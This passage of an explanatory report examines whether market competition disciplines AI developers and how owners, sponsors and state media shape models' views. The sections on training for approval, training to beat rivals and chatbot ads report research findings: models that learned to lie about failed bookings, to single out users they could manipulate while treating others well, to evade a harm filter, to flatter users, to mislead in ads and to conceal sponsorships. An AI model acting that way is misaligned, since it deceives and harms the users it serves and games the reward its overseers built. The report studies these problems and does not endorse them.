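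Under Tsoy's formula for sales, if two agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency that cuts its accident costs gets a sales increase two thirds larger when its rival doesn't do the same. Competition makes these agencies careful because they gain customers by having fewer accidents, whereas it makes the developers in Gan's model hurry.

The developer has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

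### When customers can punish a harm

Customers can discipline an owner only if they can see the harm, suffer it themselves and have a better alternative. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $6 a month from each of its 100 users. The service is worth $5 a month more to each user than it costs them, and a rival offers the same deal. The owner is considering a feature that keeps users talking to the AI for longer. Each month, it would add $3 per user to profits but do $4 of harm, a net loss of $1.

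| Who bears the harm | Users who notice | Is there a rival? | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as the owner rejects the feature | – | Yes | $600 |
| Users | All | Yes | $0 |
| Users | One in five | Yes | $720 |
| Users | All | No | $900 |
| Other people | All | Yes | $900 |

If all users notice that the feature harms them, they move to the rival. But the feature is profitable as long as fewer than a third of them notice and leave. Without a rival, users stay even if they know about the harm, because the service is still worth $1 more to them than it costs. They also stay if the harm falls on other people, unless they object on moral grounds.

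If victims recover the full $4 in court, profit falls from $900 to $500 and the owner drops the feature. If they recover less than three quarters of the damage on average, the owner still makes more money by keeping it.

Some harms are easier for customers to recognise than others. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files does obvious damage to the person who pays for it, so its developer has a strong reason to fix it. Subtly bad advice also harms the user but is harder to recognise. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge the safety of aviation software.

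Other harms fall on people who never chose the product. Courts or agencies buy programs for assessing defendants before trial, but a biased program mostly harms the accused. Microsoft asked for regulation of its own facial recognition business partly because the technology could help suppress political speech and the market gave companies too little reason to prevent that. The hazard externality in models of an AI race is an extreme case, since a catastrophe would also kill or ruin people who never used the product.

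### Training for approval

Competition also gives developers a reason to train models on whatever customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined where this can lead. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by language models. They then trained it to give more of the replies that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down, repeating the process until the ratings stopped rising.

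The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed without users' knowledge, and the model learned to tell them that their trip was booked. In another, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

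Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most simulated users did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and to treat everyone else properly. This is a serious problem for market discipline, because the other 98 per cent could honestly recommend the product while the 2 per cent it harmed gave it good ratings.

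The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests. A greedy owner who didn't investigate further could show those scores to a regulator. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

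The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often that happens in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setting about risky decisions unrealistic. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but they did not test any of the models on real people.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

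In April 2025, a milder version of this problem occurred in ChatGPT. While updating GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the company's *Expanding on sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI later concluded that the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

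Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But it did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying a new version with everyone else's. OpenAI released it on 25 April. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

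OpenAI announced four days later that it was withdrawing the update. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In this case, customers got the flattery corrected by complaining rather than leaving. But their own ratings had helped cause it, and the A/B tests had shown that they liked the new version. The complaints worked because the flattery was too obvious to miss, and milder flattery can last much longer.

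In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. A simulated user brought up delusions, conspiracy theories or invented science in 14 conversations with each model. GPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced delusions, made the conversation more emotional or gave harmful advice three times as often per reply as GPT-5. The improvement suggests that OpenAI could reduce the problem, but GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely contradicted them.

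Outsiders may also struggle to check whether such an improvement lasts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test two months later through OpenAI's interface for programmers, a model with the same name gave the opposite result.

Users disagree about who is to blame for chatbots' flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions in which many users thought the flattery was a deliberate decision to keep them using the product. Others blamed training on human ratings, or users themselves. Some who noticed the flattery stopped confiding in the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks.

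*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to pre-training and the training on chosen examples that follows it, before any training on people's ratings. Training on ratings can still make sycophancy worse, as it seems to have done in GPT-4o. But if most of it arises earlier, a company can't excuse a flattering model by saying that its customers asked for one.

### Training to beat a rival

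A company may also train a model to win sales or votes from a competitor. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote advertisements for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people commented on them and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning version and, in their more effective method, also on the comments. They instructed it to stay truthful throughout.

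The table shows the results of that method. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests against that version. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged how many of the messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
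| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods when populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour were also counted. The exceptions both involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

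El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, which sound more dramatic. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, for example, rose by 189 per cent, but from a low level. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run that raised sales by 6.3 per cent increased deception by only 6 per cent. Qwen's advertisements became more misleading without selling noticeably better, so some of the deception didn't benefit the seller.

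Real people preferred the trained Llama model's advertisements in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), close to the simulated result. El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people, and they asked which description would make people more likely to buy but did not measure actual purchases.

Later experiments with related tasks have had mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training a small model to maximise its own gains from bargaining made it more deceptive, although the researchers never rewarded deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), briefly rewarding a model for business results during training changed its rate of deception by only two percentage points, which could be chance. Training the same kind of model towards honest outcomes made it lie less often. The risk therefore depends on what an owner rewards,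 and a greedy owner will tend to reward sales.

### When a sponsor pays for the answer

Advertising gives an owner a direct reason to influence what users buy. Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and had extended them to 11 more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the ads reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). The industry had earlier called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

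In January, OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. In February, Anthropic said it would keep ads out of its assistant, Claude. Several experiments have tested what could happen if an owner abandoned such a promise.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as an assistant on a travel website. The system prompt encouraged them to favour certain airlines, but did not order them to. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

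Such large differences ought to help an honest company win customers. But customers would first have to find out about the differences, and even the better models concealed a lot. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose a sponsorship 98 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 failed 89 per cent.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books. The last column below shows how accurate the answers were, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing.

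| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

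The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. OpenAI's promise to label its ads would therefore offer little protection by itself, and its promise to keep ads out of the answers matters much more.

Persuasion did not clearly harm the readers. Salvi and colleagues let them swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to do so. The sponsored books were presumably about as good as the rest, since sponsorship was random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites this result as a reason to distinguish what a chatbot gets people to choose from how well the choice serves them. The distinction is fair, but a buyer of one of Wu and colleagues' sponsored flights would have lost several hundred dollars.

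Users can protect themselves if they suspect that a model's recommendations favour sponsors. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent.

The same trick helps people in trouble less, because they may not know what to compare. Maier and colleagues also used the system prompt to instruct models to promote payday lenders, then had a user in financial distress ask for help. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These customers bear the harm themselves, and other companies would serve them, but that doesn't help them if they can't tell good advice from bad.

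The law can restrain some of this. US consumer protection law forbids deceptive selling, and Wu and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance covers rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment. A regulator can also demand to see a system prompt, which no customer can do.

### Character.AI and the limits of leaving

Character.AI offered conversations with AI companions. It grew quickly and reached a valuation of more than $1 billion, but then faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

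The market rewarded the product while it was growing. Many users were attached to it, and a child who depends on a companion is poorly placed to judge whether it is doing harm. Parents might have judged better, but they were not part of the conversations. Rival suppliers are also little use to someone who wants one particular character. The pressure to change therefore came largely from the courts, after people had died. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason the company failed, since such a service is expensive to run and competes with the large developers' assistants.

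Bankruptcy is a severe penalty for the owner, but it also limits what victims can recover. Askell and colleagues note that a company can't lose more than it can pay, so it has too little reason to guard against the largest harms. Character.AI reported that a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was about 3 per cent of Character.AI's former valuation.

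Character.AI will continue under its new owner, who will also receive users' data, except data from users under 18. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that officials objected to a sale of the conversations. Users who leave an owner they distrust can't take back what they have already told a chatbot or choose who buys those conversations.

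### Would a monopolist behave better?

A monopolist has less need to please its customers. In the invented example above, the harmful feature is profitable when there is no rival, even if all the users know about it. Askell and colleagues likewise expect a company that can keep competitors out to have weaker market incentives for safety. It would still have some, because people can refuse to buy the product at all.

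But a monopolist has less need to hurry. In Gan's model, a lone developer runs a much lower risk of catastrophe than three racing developers. A real monopolist could spend an extra six months testing an AI system without losing customers to a rival.

A monopolist might also have less reason to deceive people. El and Zou's models became more misleading by learning to beat another version of the same advertisement, and a monopolist would not face that pressure. But Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate simulated users without any competitor, because its training rewarded it for winning their approval. A monopolist that sells advertising or subscriptions would still want its users' approval, so removing rivals would do more to slow a race than to stop a greedy owner from deceiving people.

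Governments can keep several companies in the market and make them pay for more of the harm they cause. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, although very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. Experts quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, disagree about how much pressure companies already feel to avoid causing harm. One expects competition to push companies to release models even when they know serious harm is likely. Another thinks companies will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash it would cause.

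The survey also describes a proposal for developers to jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. Each would then have a financial reason to look for harms that its rivals' customers never see, because it would share the cost of compensating the victims. The insurer would need enough money to cover a large accident, and the developers would have to let in inspectors chosen by their competitors.

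## Do AI systems take on the views and interests of those who build them?

A chatbot that favours a sponsor's flights costs its users money, and a careful user can find that out by comparing prices. Users will find it harder to notice that a chatbot leans towards its owner's politics, is lenient towards the company that built it or repeats a government's flattering account of itself. Researchers have measured all three. Competition helps if the slant comes from the owner, because users can switch to another developer, but switching won't help if it comes from text that every developer trains on.

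### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X, which Musk also owns. In 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a frequent concern of Musk's, according to WUSF (2025).

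The New York Times tested how far such fixes went by putting 41 political questions to Grok under each of the system prompts it had collected from different times. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). At least 21 answers therefore moved right and about 14 moved left, so the net shift was smaller than the headlines suggested.

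The test is well designed because the reporters could change the prompt and leave the rest of the system alone. Comparing Grok with ChatGPT could not isolate the prompt's effect, since the two also differ in their training. But the test used only 41 questions, and a model's answer to the same question can vary from one attempt to the next.

One of the questions was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer. In June, it told X users that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and again promised a fix. With the prompt from 6 July, which included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, Grok said the left was responsible for more violent incidents (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's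 answers*).

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, this instruction led Grok to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for a time.

xAI blamed an update to the code around Grok, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". The update had supposedly made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users of X. xAI also said that an "unintended action" had given Grok instructions such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). This may well explain the worst posts. It doesn't explain the direction of the change, because xAI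 had added a very similar instruction on purpose a few days earlier. On 15 July, a week after the scandal, the company brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

### What a system prompt can change

Developers can use a system prompt to instruct a model which sources to distrust, what tone to take and what to say about a particular subject. These instructions take effect for every user at once. On 8 July, Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, with a prompt that included an instruction not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

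The prompt affects only the product that uses it. xAI also sold businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", and The Decoder reports that it answered the same political questions about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the slant in the public Grok therefore came from its prompt rather than from the model's parameters.

A prompt can't replace what the model learned in training, which is probably why so many of Grok's answers on social issues still differed from what Musk wanted. Musk seemed to agree when he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised that the next model would be better (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). Prompts are also limited in making models neutral. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov,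 Korzh and colleagues (2025) had models judge historical events on which American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts disagree. Simple instructions to be unbiased did little to stop the models from favouring particular countries.

Prompts are also an imprecise way to control a model. A sentence meant to make Grok less polite about politics seems to have made it less careful about Nazism too. And because prompts are easy to edit, people other than the owner can misuse them. In May 2025, an employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa without permission, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI removed the passage.

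An owner's opinions may also influence an AI system less directly. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 to take sides between Israel and Palestine. For one user, it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, noted that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel". For another, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine" (*New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*). It is unclear whether anybody at xAI intended Grok to consult Musk's views.

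Outsiders can read a prompt if the company publishes it. By 8 July, users had found Grok's new instruction to assume that the media are biased, and were accusing xAI of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). If an owner gets frustrated with prompts and retrains the model instead, there is no such text to read. Retraining is therefore harder to detect as well as more thorough, and in the extreme case it could produce a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

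### A change that nobody announced

Outsiders sometimes discover a change only because they happen to be testing at the time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution, then argued that migration harms the genetic interests of ethnic groups. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject that argument, partly because genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them.

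Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, the web version of Grok gave scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Between 8 and 11 November, it gave scores from 70 to 75, with an average of 71. Grok averaged 24.8 in both rounds when accessed through xAI's programming interface for software developers. xAI published no explanation, although Musk had shared a post on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompts.

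A new prompt or a switch to another model could explain the jump. Later in November, a version called Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 through the programming interface, so xAI may have started using that version on the web. The measurements show that something changed for ordinary users within about two weeks, but they can't show what it was or whether anyone wanted Grok to endorse that statement.

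By February 2026, the web version had changed again, and 13 of its 15 answers were zero. The model of the same name still gave 75 through the programming interface. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction, because the versions of Grok that reasoned before answering gave moderate scores with explanations. Google's and OpenAI's models also differed by more than 20 points between the web and the programming interface in some rounds. Such instability is therefore weak evidence of political intent, but it makes it harder for customers to choose the most trustworthy product, because a product may have changed since they compared it with others.

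### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Every AI company has an interest in its own reputation, whatever its owner's politics. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models protect their developer's reputation. Finke and Casper gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company. They used 25 questions, such as whether the story was accurate, how it reflected on the chief executive and whether the user should cancel a subscription. Other AI models graded the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper registered their main predictions and methods in advance.

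A simple average would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable to every company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 3.4 on stories about its own maker and 3.0 on the rest, which looks like 0.4 points of favouritism. If rivals' models also score 0.3 points higher on those stories than on the rest, the stories are probably milder, and only 0.1 points of favouritism remain. Finke and Casper corrected for this with a statistical model that also allowed for differences between questions and graders.

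The result is on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model gives its maker the most favourable answers possible and every other company the least favourable. The third column converts this into points on the original five-point scale.

| Company | Favouritism | In points out of 5 | Range among its three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
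| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 | −0.003 to 0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 | −0.026 to 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

The results for the first four companies are far too large to be due to chance, while those for the last three are consistent with no favouritism. So a company can evidently build a capable model without this bias. Nationality doesn't explain the pattern, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese.

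Individual answers often sound like advice a sensible friend might give. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 how to respond to the story of a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, the model called this a matter of service quality, not trust, and advised keeping the subscription. The bias toward Anthropic becomes visible only across thousands of answers, and no customer will compare that many.

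Anthropic's result may partly reflect its models' doubts that the stories were genuine. A keyword search suggested that they expressed such doubts in 22 per cent of answers about Anthropic and 9 per cent of answers about other companies. However, only two models, both Anthropic's, sometimes told users who had made them and advised scepticism for that reason.

The study can't show whose answers are right. Grok may be too lenient about xAI, or rival companies' models may be too harsh on it. Few of the stories concerned DeepSeek or Alibaba. For all four companies with a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased or tied for least. That might be real progress, but newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, and most of the differences between versions are within the margin of error.

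Competition is a fairly good remedy for AI models' bias towards the companies that build them. Each company's models favour only their own maker, so somebody who wants a frank account of xAI's record can ask Claude or Gemini. This works only for people who suspect a bias, and only while they have several good assistants to choose from.

### Political figures in six languages

National bias is harder to trace, because a model's makers, main language and training text often come from the same place. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) examined 19 models at the end of 2024, including American, Chinese, Russian, European and Arab ones. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported.

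In a new conversation, the researchers showed the model its own description of each person and asked how positive or negative it was. The original request for a description gave no hint that they were interested in the model's opinions, so the descriptions are probably closer to what ordinary users see than answers to a political questionnaire would be. The researchers also labelled each person with causes they supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or the free market, and averaged the ratings for each cause.

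The language of the question clearly affected how favourable the models' answers were to different people. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to supporters of the People's Republic of China and much harsher on its critics. Answers in Russian were more favourable to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. Answers in English, French and Spanish were more favourable to advocates of human rights, equality and the environment.

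The models also differed in similar ways depending on their developers' home region. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much higher.

Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's was the most favourable to progressive causes. xAI's Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty, but it was not yet an outlier, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to it. In China, Baidu's model favoured China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Baidu sells mainly at home while Alibaba targets customers abroad. If so, both a company's owner and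 its customers influence its model's politics.

The paper's title goes further than its method can support. Buyl and colleagues measured the views models express but not the views of the people who built them, and they did not try to identify causes.

### Origin and language, separately

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the developer's influence from that of the language. Its latest version covers five Chinese models, five American and one French, all from 2026. Each model responded in English and Mandarin to statements about seven topics on which the United States and China disagree.

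Every statement also appeared in reverse. For example, one said that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its counterpart said the opposite. A model that agrees with everything averages zero, so only consistent opinions count. France's Mistral agreed with statements more readily than any other model, but it turned out to be neutral.

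On a scale from −2 (fully on China's side) to +2 (fully on America's), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by 0.84 on average, so language mattered about as much as origin. The two effects roughly add together.

| | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American model | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese model | −0.33 | −1.17 |

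So an American model answering in Mandarin is about as favourable to China as a Chinese model answering in English. When Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese, the models moved towards China by only 0.12, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from something specific to Mandarin.

### How state media reach other countries' models

American companies have no obvious reason to make their models friendlier to the Chinese government in Mandarin. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the friendlier answers come from training data. A government that controls its media also influences the supply of text in its language, and developers everywhere train on that text. The evidence comes from six studies, the first five mainly about China.

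The first study looked for state-coordinated Chinese media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. That was about 41 times the figure for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

Companies might have filtered this material out, so the second study tested commercial models directly. The models correctly completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3 to 10 per cent of the time when given the first half. They did no worse on these than on phrases from ordinary web pages, so they had probably seen much of this kind of text.

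The third study was an experiment in which researchers further pre-trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After training on as few as 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after the extra training it said that China "is not an autocratic country" and described its socialist system as a form of democracy.

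This is the best evidence that the text can cause the bias, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, notes that recently added documents influence a model more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are mixed with an enormous amount of other text.

The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, first with questions the researchers wrote and then questions from real users. In a blind comparison, nine human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3 per cent of the time. Larger models showed a bigger difference, so the problem may persist as models improve. Answers to questions about Russia and North Korea showed the same pattern.

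The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries with a dominant language of their own. In countries with little media freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and the local-language ones were sometimes slightly more critical. A later repeat with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries found the same pattern.

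In this comparison, the same model answers in both languages, so the developer's nationality can't explain the differences between countries. But countries without a free press differ from others in more than their media. For instance, some of their languages have little text online, and developers may do less safety training in them. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational and rely on the Chinese studies to show how the influence works.

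The finding by Waight and colleagues matters for the debate about owners because a state can influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. It can do so without an agent inside the developer, and even without intending to. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence models, but they expect governments to try as more people rely on AI.

Competition between developers offers little protection against views that models pick up from the web, since the developers all train on much the same web text. Someone in Vietnam who distrusts one company's chatbot can switch to another and get similar answers about the Vietnamese government. Asking in English would help more, for those who can.

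### Studies that find little regional difference

Other researchers have looked for regional bias and found hardly any. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose a party. The models' answers put them slightly left of centre, and their country of origin made no detectable difference (p = 0.872). The leading models from different families agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians from the same party did.

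Even the lean to the left depended on how it was measured. When Barmettler had eight leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendum proposals, most of them agreed more with the centre parties than with the left. Grok voted no 45 times, rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, so its votes reflected a general tendency to reject change more than Musk's politics.

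*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from 2023 and 2024 and also found no significant link between a developer's region and its models' positions on issues that divide American parties. Several of the Chinese and Middle Eastern models gave too few valid answers to classify, which made a link harder to detect. The study did find that models from different regions showed different levels of concern about subjects such as discrimination.

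Two more indirect tests gave mixed results. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy" or "the aggressor" without saying who that was. The four Chinese models made similar choices, but the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5 were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested which languages models favour when sources in different languages contradict each other. Eastern and Western models both tended to give more weight to Chinese and less to Russian, with only some evidence that they favoured their home language.

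The disagreement with Buyl and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the studies covered different topics, including some on which the Chinese government has no position, such as the Swiss minimum wage. In Guey and colleagues' test, American and Chinese models differed by only 0.14 points on the role of the dollar and 0.38 on trade, but by 1.18 on Xinjiang and 1.50 on Taiwan. A model's country of origin seems to matter most on questions of sovereignty, so a broad questionnaire can easily miss its effect.

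### Before and after post-training

The experiment with Llama 2 shows that pre-training text can change a model's politics, but not that it is the main cause in real products. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that most geopolitical bias appears after pre-training. They tested seven small open-weight models before and after post-training.

The models read short scenarios about two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' names, and they based their main results on the 31 of the 79 scenarios in which most models gave consistent answers.

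Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. After post-training, the three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, showed no clear preference for or against China before post-training, but its odds of siding with China afterwards were about 18 to 1. The fourth Chinese model, from 01.AI, moved slightly against China.

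The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. If each model were equally likely to move toward its maker's side or away from it, at least six of the seven would move the same way about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up strongly favourable to China. One of the six, Zhipu's model, was far from neutral at the start, possibly because its published "base" version had already had some post-training. Excluding it leaves five out of six, which is weaker evidence.

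A model fresh from pre-training also does little except continue text, so it may have preferences that multiple-choice questions fail to reveal. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out. If so, post-training might bring out a bias that was already there. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It covers nine models and 24 disputes, including Kashmir and the war in Ukraine, and concludes that some of the bias comes from pre-training. It reports that changing the language of the question altered models' positions more than any other method tried.

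Pre-training and post-training probably both contribute. Pre-training gives a model different associations in different languages, and post-training affects which of them show up in its answers and how strongly. This would explain why language and origin had such similar effects in Guey and colleagues' test. Each developer does its own post-training, so an owner doesn't need to control the world's supply of text to give a model a national slant.

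### Deliberate shaping and inherited bias

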